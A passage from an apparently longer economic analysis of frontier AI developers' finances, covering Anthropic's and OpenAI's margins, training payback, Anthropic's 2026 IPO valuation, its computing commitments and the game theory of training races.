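Free users probably explain part of the difference. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, only 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic has fewer free users to support. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million in the first half, and including that cost would lower Anthropic's gross margin from 85% to about 81%.

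The split between serving and training costs isn't exact. Anthropic doesn't explain how it divides its shared pool of chips, and its research computing includes employees' own use of Claude, so outsiders can't work out what training alone cost. If $1 billion of the $5.9 billion for research and internal use was spent serving customers, the gross margin would be 79%, but the operating result would stay the same.

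Two reported figures for OpenAI's 2025 gross margin differ by 10 percentage points, presumably because they count different costs. *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (TechSpot, 2026) gives the cost of revenue as $7.5 billion, which implies a gross margin of 43%. That cost comes from OpenAI's audited accounts, which Zitron (2026) first reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*. *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (The Decoder, 2026) cites internal documents that gave an adjusted gross margin of 33%.

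Total computing cost as a share of revenue can be calculated without dividing the chips between uses. Anthropic's share fell from 201% in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It was about 48% in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58% in the third.

Anthropic's second-quarter results were partly a windfall, because it had ordered most of its chips long before and demand then grew much faster than its computing bill. In the third quarter it had to buy expensive capacity at short notice, which made up about half of its computing cost. Anthropic expects to use more of this capacity in the near term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). OpenAI also had to buy costly capacity to meet unexpected demand in 2025,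 and its adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33% instead of rising to the planned 46%.

### Testing the accounts by model

In Amodei's 2025 example, training costs rise faster than in the earlier table, with each model costing ten times as much to train as the last. A developer spends $100 million in 2023 on a model that earns $200 million in 2024. That year it also spends $1 billion on a second model, which earns $2 billion in 2025. It then spends $10 billion on a third model in 2025.

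Each of the two finished models has earned twice its training cost, but the company loses $100 million in the first year, $800 million in the second and $8 billion in the third. In the earlier formula, *m* (what a model earns relative to its training cost) is 2 and *a* (how many times more each model costs to train than the last) is 10.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough test by half-year instead of by model. The second row of the table is what remains after subtracting the other costs, and is mostly research.

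| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Left after serving, partner fees and marketing | $0.02 billion | $10.8 billion |
| Research, administration and other costs | $2.2 billion | $11.4 billion |
| Operating result | −$2.1 billion | −$0.7 billion |

What Anthropic had left in the first half of 2026 was about five times its research and other costs of a year earlier, so *m* is about 5. Those costs had grown 5.3-fold, so *a* is 5.3. Anthropic lost a little money because *a* was slightly larger than *m*. Compared with Amodei's example, its research seems to have paid off much better, and its costs grew more slowly.

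However, this assumes that research takes a year to pay off. According to the prospectus, more than 80% of third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. Much of the research behind them must therefore have been more recent, when Anthropic was spending more. Comparing the earnings with research and other costs in the same six months lowers *m* to 0.94. The true return is probably between these figures, a range too wide to establish that each Claude model repays its own training.

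Sevilla and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 did much worse, earning back only about 40% of what OpenAI spent on research in the months before the model's release. Similarly, OpenAI's later accounts show that its gross profit in the first quarter of 2026 was about 46% of its average quarterly research spending in 2025.

Sevilla and colleagues think such a model may still be a good investment, because it can attract customers and investors, and some of the research carries over to its successors. This defence is weaker if each successor also fails to pay for itself, since someone has to recover the money eventually.

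### Why training resembles a running cost

*How to think about AI company finances* (Lee, 2026) compares AI developers to a growing chain of coffee shops. Each shop pays $6,000 a month in rent and earns $2 on every cup after paying for beans. It sells 250 cups in its first month and 250 more each month after that, so it covers its rent in the twelfth month and makes a profit each month of its second year. A chain that keeps opening shops can report bigger losses every year even though every shop will eventually be profitable.

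Lee's test is whether a company earns something on each sale. OpenAI and Anthropic both pass, unlike MoviePass, which sold access to cinema tickets for much less than the tickets cost.

But an AI model rarely has a good second year. If a better coffee shop had opened next door after six months and taken all the customers, Lee's first shop would have lost $25,500 without ever making a monthly profit. Models win customers faster than a coffee shop does, but they have less time to earn back their cost.

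The usefulness of accounts by model also depends on how long a model lasts. A company normally spreads the cost of a factory over the years the factory will operate, but it usually counts research as an expense when it pays for it. Amodei's approach in effect treats the cost of a model like the cost of a factory.

Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on a new model every six months. If each model lasts five years and its cost is spread evenly over that time, the first year's expense is only $1.5 billion, although the developer spent $10 billion. If each model lasts six months, the expense is the full $10 billion. A developer whose models last only six months can't stop training and live off its existing models for long, so training is in effect a regular cost of staying in business.

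Growth could explain much of Anthropic's 80% figure, which seems to put the company close to that position. Quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $17.0 billion between the first and third quarters. If customers spent all of that increase on new models and kept spending the original $4.7 billion on old ones, new models would account for 72% of third-quarter revenue. Some customers also move to a new Claude because Anthropic offers one, and would otherwise have kept paying for the old one. So the figure doesn't mean that Anthropic would lose 80% of its revenue within six months if it stopped training.

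It would probably still lose a lot. Rivals would keep releasing better models, and many of Anthropic's customers already pay OpenAI as well.

### Where the profit goes

Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI. On 17 November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, roughly double the figure a year earlier, and a net profit of $65.3 billion (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). About 93% of the revenue came from data centres. Nvidia's profit was about 2.4 times the combined third-quarter revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI.

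Nvidia kept 56 cents of every dollar of revenue. Anthropic had an operating loss of about three cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, and OpenAI lost $1.09 per dollar before counting stock pay. Nvidia sells to the whole industry, so only part of its profit comes from these two developers, directly or through the companies that rent them chips. It also gets paid regardless of which developer has the best model.

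Cloud companies also receive a large part of developers' spending. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025, and almost half of its $34 billion in total costs, went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Microsoft has to pay for data centres and chips out of that money. Anthropic rents chips designed by Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's, which gives it some protection against Nvidia's prices.

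So far, suppliers have earned far more from the AI boom than the two developers have. But the suppliers' profits may not last, because developers pay for some of their computing with investors' money. If developers could spend only what they earn from customers, OpenAI at least would have to buy much less.

### What a few quarters can prove

In November 2025, Anthropic expected revenue of $15.2 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025). Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was more than twice that. The same report put its gross margin at −94% in 2024 and gave a target of 77% for 2028, which Anthropic passed in the first half of 2026.

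These results show that a company can sell frontier AI without losing money on each sale. But a business that beats its own forecast by so much within a year could also miss the next one badly. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its growth rate could decline and fluctuate, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

Growth rates have already changed quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, while OpenAI's growth rose from 18% to about 50%. Anthropic still added more revenue in the third quarter, $5.4 billion against OpenAI's $3.3 billion.

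Anthropic's customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much in total as they did then, even after counting those who left or cut back. But this growth came as businesses were first finding out what agents could do, so it can't show whether the same customers would stay if a rival offered equally good models for less. Some evidence suggests they are becoming more attached. More than half of Anthropic's customers that spend at least $100,000 a year use both its developer platform and one of its own applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025.

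Five customers brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (2026). If Anthropic had lost a quarter of its third-quarter revenue and couldn't cut its costs, its adjusted profit of $2.5 billion would have become a loss of $1.7 billion. Some revenue may also come from rivals that buy Claude's answers to train their own models. The amount isn't in the amended prospectus, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

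None of these quarters amounts to a durable profit. Anthropic has raised $141 billion since its founding, and a 12% return on that would be about $17 billion a year. At the rate of its best quarter so far, it would earn only $3.9 billion a year. This comparison is a little harsh because Anthropic still holds about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. A 12% return on the roughly $9 billion it has used would be only $1.1 billion a year. Whether Anthropic earns its cost of capital will therefore depend mostly on the return it gets from money it hasn't spent yet.

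The third quarter tested Anthropic's business to some extent. Customers disliked several of its models, OpenAI released a strong competitor in September, and both companies cut prices. Anthropic's revenue still grew by almost half, and its adjusted margin fell by only four percentage points. But customers wanted more computing capacity than Anthropic could supply, so it could sell the capacity to others if some customers left. Its business will face a harder test when there are enough chips to meet demand.

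## What valuations and training budgets assume

A share price reflects all the profit investors expect a company to make, so it covers a much longer period than a few quarters of accounts. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, when the company and its founders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous stock-market debut on record, according to The Paypers.

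Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of Anthropic shares privately, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). All seven earn money when AI developers spend on computing, so they had reasons to fund Anthropic besides the return on its shares.

### Anthropic's share price and market value

WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) put the company's value at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. The Paypers put it at about $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day, although the shares had risen by 17%. The lower figure is based on the existing shares, of which there are about 13.2 billion. The higher figure is based on the fully diluted count of about 18.5 billion, which adds shares that employees and others have a right to receive.

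| | Share price | Value of existing shares | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $1.5 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| First day's close | $97.17 | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| Lowest price, 25 November | $73.85 | $1.0 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| Close on 4 December | $126.00 | $1.7 trillion | $2.3 trillion |

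The lowest price comes from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, and the latest comes from a German article, *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026). Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* listed only 7.58 billion shares, although the market value beside it implies 13.2 billion, presumably because the figure covers only one class of share.

The diluted value is better for comparing with future profits, because employees' options cost so little to exercise that nearly all of them will become shares. It is slightly too high because it counts some awards that employees haven't yet earned.

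Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value had fallen before the listing. In early October, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers. They lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances. After technology shares plunged on 5 November, some considered a valuation of $1.1 trillion.

Anthropic's share price rose 71% from its low between 25 November and 4 December, though the company published no new results in that time. Some of the demand has little to do with the company's prospects. The analysis firm Intropic expected index funds to buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, Khaleej Times reports. Analysts also disagree about the shares' value, with price targets ranging from $135 to $300 in MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026).

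OpenAI has no public share price. Its latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) reports that the company had wanted $1.4 trillion and was still struggling to close the round in early December. A price in an unfinished round is weaker evidence of value than a market price because it partly reflects what the seller hopes to get.

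### From price to profit

A valuation can be turned around to show how much profit it requires. The relevant profit is free cash flow, the cash left after a company has paid for everything, including chips and the training of its next models. If free cash flow is *F* next year and grows at a rate *g* for ever, and investors require a return of *r*, the company is worth

*F* ÷ (*r* − *g*)

If investors require a 10% return and free cash flow grows 3% a year, a value of $1.3 trillion requires free cash flow of $1.3 trillion × 0.07 = $91 billion next year. Anthropic won't earn anything like that. If free cash flow is zero for five years and starts in the sixth, investors need an extra 10% for each year of waiting, so free cash flow in the sixth year has to be $91 billion × 1.1⁵, or about $147 billion.

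| Company value | Required return | Long-run growth | Free cash flow needed next year | Needed in year six if none comes earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.3 trillion | 10% | 3% | $91 billion | $147 billion |
| $1.3 trillion | 8% | 3% | $65 billion | $96 billion |
| $1.3 trillion | 12% | 3% | $117 billion | $206 billion |
| $1.3 trillion | 10% | 5% | $65 billion | $105 billion |
| $1.25 trillion (OpenAI) | 10% | 3% | $88 billion | $141 billion |
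| $2.3 trillion (Anthropic, diluted, 4 December) | 10% | 3% | $161 billion | $259 billion |

The last figure is about what Nvidia would earn in a year at the pace of its latest quarter. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash at the end of September and has since raised about $105 billion for itself. Subtracting this cash from the company's value lowers next year's figure by about $17 billion, but Anthropic may use up much of the cash before it makes a steady profit.

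These calculations also assume that the profit never ends. At a 10% return and 3% growth, 52% of the value comes from profits made after the tenth year. If competition removed all profit after ten years, a company would need to earn $189 billion next year, instead of $91 billion, to be worth $1.3 trillion. A buyer at these prices is therefore relying heavily on durable profit, in an industry where leads have rarely lasted more than about three months.

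In June 2026, PitchBook did a similar calculation for Anthropic's valuation at the time, $965 billion. Assuming a 12% return and 3% growth, it concluded that Anthropic needed $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030. PitchBook expected a mature business with a gross margin of 40 to 50% to keep 30 to 35% of revenue as free cash flow, so Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue that year. No software company had sustained the growth needed to reach that revenue at this size.

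PitchBook's gross margin subtracts all computing costs, including training, so it isn't comparable with the 85% in Anthropic's accounts. By PitchBook's measure, Anthropic's margin was about 52% in the second quarter and 42% in the third, still within the required range. The price has changed much more than the margin. Scaled up to a price of $2.3 trillion, PitchBook's conditions would require revenue of roughly $820 billion to $1.07 trillion in 2030, compared with an annual rate of $68 billion in the third quarter.

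Anthropic's prospectus suggests this revenue could come from knowledge work, which it values at more than $40 trillion a year worldwide. Cabot Wealth (2026), an investment adviser, is unimpressed by the prospectus's examples of what Claude does for knowledge workers, such as saving PayPal's sales staff an average of 45 minutes a week.

Saving 45 minutes in a 40-hour week saves about 1.9% of the work, and that share of $40 trillion is $750 billion a year. But the saving would go first to customers, and Anthropic would get only what it could charge under competition. At a 30% margin, producing the $147 billion of free cash flow in the first row of the table would take $490 billion of revenue, about two-thirds of the saving. At the 1% grocery-store margin in Goldstein and Salib's scenario, it would take $14.7 trillion.

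### A small chance of dominance

An investor could doubt all of this and still buy the shares. Suppose one developer may end up dominating the market, and that dominance would be worth $20 trillion today. Suppose Anthropic is worth $300 billion otherwise. If *p* is its chance of dominance, the company is worth

*p* × $20 trillion + (1 − *p*) × $300 billion

A chance of success of about 5% implies a valuation of $1.3 trillion, and a chance of about 10% implies $2.3 trillion. On this view, the price is fair even though shareholders will most likely lose most of their money. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation would also require a chance of about 5%. Investors in both companies can be reasonable, since the chances add up to far less than 100%.

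This may also explain why the price moves so much. Under these assumptions, the rise from $73.85 to $126 in nine days means that investors' estimate of *p* went from about 5% to about 10%, which can easily happen when the estimate is so vague.

The prize has to be enormous, though. At a 10% return and 3% growth, a $20 trillion valuation requires free cash flow of $1.4 trillion next year, or about $2.3 trillion in year six if there is none before then. Governments might well tax or regulate a company that earned that much, and Anthropic lists AI-specific taxes among its risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The argument can also justify almost any price, because nobody can measure the prize or the chance of winning it. So a high valuation is weak evidence for the single-winner theory, since investors who expect good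 ordinary profits might pay as much as those who expect a 5% chance of dominance.

### Anthropic's computing commitments

By November 2026, Anthropic had signed contracts to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. CNN Chile reports how much is due in the first year and by the end of 2030, and the rest can be calculated from those figures.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
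|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion |

The total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected spending under deals without fixed dollar amounts, according to the National Law Review. Most of that is for Google's chips.

Anthropic can get out of some of these contracts much more easily than others. The amounts in the next table come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), and the terms come from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which describes an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus.

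| Supplier | Commitment | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased equipment) | About $161 billion | Only in a default |
| Google | About $121 billion | It must pay for any shortfall in use |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Either side can leave with 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | It must pay for any shortfall in use |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract |

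If Anthropic uses only $80 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it will still owe Amazon the remaining $30 billion of its $110 billion commitment. Mint's *Explained* adds that only a serious breach by Amazon would release Anthropic from this obligation.

*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of the total as conditional, because either a supplier still needs financing, buildings or approvals, or someone has a right to terminate. That leaves at most $682 billion, about three-quarters of the total, firm. Only $4.3 billion of the conditional spending falls before October 2027, so these conditions give Anthropic little relief if demand weakens next year.

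The SpaceX deals are the most flexible and cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Anthropic can give notice on the first from January 2027 and on the second from March. But SpaceX can also end the deals, and Cape Fear Advisors point out that it could do so before Anthropic's replacement computing capacity arrives. Anthropic would then lose capacity that customers still wanted.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that these payments are fixed, while customers can leave at any time. Hindustan Times notes that the commitments are nearly seven times the cash Anthropic held in September. That ratio overstates the burden, because half the payments are due after 2030 and revenue from customers will cover many of the others.

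A harsher and more useful test assumes that revenue never grows again and stays at the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year. Costs other than computing, excluding stock pay, took about 27% of revenue that quarter, which would leave about $50 billion a year for computing. By the end of 2030, the commitments would exceed the money available for computing by a total of about $237 billion, almost exactly the cash that Anthropic has after its listing. It could just about pay its bills until then, but it would enter 2031 with no cash and $448 billion still to pay.

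If a price war also cut Anthropic's prices by 20% and customers bought no more, the money would run out about six months sooner. Anthropic needs to sell about 2.3 times its third-quarter volume at today's prices, or 2.9 times after the price cut, to cover the payments of late 2027 to 2030 out of revenue. It could reach either level if growth continues at roughly its recent rate. The danger is a long period in which usage grows but revenue doesn't, as happened among Ramp's customers in October.

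Some of the financing would become more expensive if the business weakened. Anthropic may pay Broadcom for equipment with up to $42 billion of convertible notes, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). The notes carry 9% interest, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. On $10 billion of notes, annual interest would rise from $900 million to $1.3 billion, and Broadcom could convert them into shares worth almost $11.8 billion.

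Suppliers share the risk too. For one $63 billion equipment deal, Broadcom has promised lenders that they will recover at least 72.5% of what they are owed if Anthropic stops paying. If Anthropic stopped paying when it owed $40 billion, and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay the lenders $9 billion and they would lose $11 billion.

OpenAI has about $750 billion of computing commitments to 2030, according to Hindustan Times, compared with Anthropic's $447.5 billion over a similar period. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. Freedom Bunker reports that OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times this year's. That would still be well below its computing commitments, which average more than $180 billion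 a year.

### When a training run pays for itself

Developers will use much of this computing to train models. The earlier payback test counted all of a model's gross profit. To test whether the lead itself pays, let *e* be the extra monthly profit from having the best model instead of one only as good as rivals'. If a run costs *K* and gives a lead of *T* months, the lead pays for it only if

*e* × *T* > *K*

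If a $10 billion training run earns the developer an extra $1.5 billion for each month its model leads, the lead must last about seven months to recover the cost. A three-month lead would recover only $4.5 billion. For a lead that short to justify the run by itself, the developer would have to earn about $3.3 billion extra a month.

By this test hardly anyone should be training frontier models. But the rule compares a leading model with an equal one, and a developer that skips the run won't stay equal. Let *L* be the monthly profit it would lose by falling behind, and *M* the number of months until it could recover. The run is now worthwhile if

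*e* × *T* + *L* × *M* > *K*

Suppose skipping a generation costs $1 billion a month for a year. Avoiding that loss is worth $12 billion, which brings the total benefit to $16.5 billion, so the developer should go ahead. It should do so even if it expects no lead, because $12 billion is more than the run costs.

OpenAI's experience this autumn suggests that losses of this size are realistic. Its sales rose after it released GPT-6 in September but then stalled, largely because GPT-6.2 disappointed customers, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Hindustan Times article. Annualised revenue at the end of November was nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast, a gap of about $1 billion a month. The lost profit is smaller than the lost revenue, and the forecast may have been too high. But OpenAI would probably have lost more if it hadn't released a new model at all.

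Training runs can also fail, and Financial Express reports that Anthropic warns of this in its prospectus. In the example, the developer gets the $16.5 billion only if the new model is good, so the run needs at least a 61% chance of success to be worth $10 billion.

### Why developers spend more than they would like

A developer loses profit by falling behind only because its rivals keep training. Suppose two developers can each spend $4 billion or $10 billion on their next model. If they spend the same amount, each earns $12 billion of gross profit. If one spends more, it earns $20 billion and the other earns $4 billion. The table shows what a developer has left after paying for training.

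| | Rival spends $4 billion | Rival spends $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer spends $4 billion** | $8 billion | $0 |
| **Developer spends $10 billion** | $10 billion | $2 billion |

Each developer does better by spending $10 billion, whatever its rival does. Both therefore spend it and keep $2 billion each, though they would have kept $8 billion each if both had held back. A coordinated slowdown could avoid this outcome, but it has the legal and practical problems already described.

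The example assumes that better models only move customers from one developer to the other. Better models can also bring in new customers, and much of Anthropic's growth has come from work that earlier models couldn't do. If larger training runs raised the two developers' combined gross profit from $24 billion to more than $36 billion, both would be better off spending heavily, so there would be no trap. The race is most wasteful once new models stop opening new markets.

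Managers who believe that one developer may win everything have another reason to spend. If dominance is worth $20 trillion, a $10 billion training run pays for itself if it raises the chance of dominance by 0.05 percentage points. An effect that small is impossible to measure, so a manager who believes in the prize can justify almost any budget. Large training budgets therefore show what developers believe or fear, but are poor evidence that the spending will be profitable.

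### What short leads mean for training budgets

If leads stay short and new models stop expanding the market much, developers could cut their training budgets. Small developers have more reason to, since they have fewer customers to lose by falling behind. Existing contracts limit how much a large developer can save. Training on chips that Anthropic must pay for anyway costs it almost nothing extra, unless customers would pay to use them instead. A glut of computing capacity could therefore lead developers to train more while losing money.

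A developer could also let others go first and copy them. Suppose that following costs $3 billion instead of $10 billion, and that the follower loses $1 billion a month until it catches up. With the earlier figures, leading for *T* months is worth 1.5*T* + 12 − 10 (in billions of dollars), and following is worth 12 − *T* − 3. Following is worth more when the lead is shorter than 2.8 months. That is close to how long leads have lasted, so small changes in how fast rivals catch up could change which strategy is more profitable.

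Developers can't all follow, however. If everyone waited, there would be nothing new to copy, and a developer that moved first might have a longer lead because its rivals had cut their own research. One or two developers could end up paying for most of the advances while the others stay a few months behind. The leaders would then have to earn enough from their existing customers to make up for the research that others copy.

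In the example, slowing copying enough to extend a lead from three months to six is worth another $4.5 billion, so a leading developer could afford to spend a lot on keeping its methods secret. For the reasons above, limiting who can see which experiments would help more than delaying the finished model's release.

Mergers would reduce the duplication most directly. If the two developers in the table merged, they could spend the $10 billion once instead of twice. Without raising prices, they would keep $14 billion together, compared with $2 billion each when separate. Competition authorities would probably object to a merger between leading developers, but a weaker developer could run out of money and its customers could move to the remaining ones. The survivors might then spend the savings on larger training runs to compete with each other, as Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs predicts.

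Suppliers may delay this process for years. Google, Amazon and Broadcom together expect about $390 billion from Anthropic under contracts that would be worth much less if it failed. They would have good reason to lend it more money or renegotiate its payments, even if shareholders no longer expected a profit.
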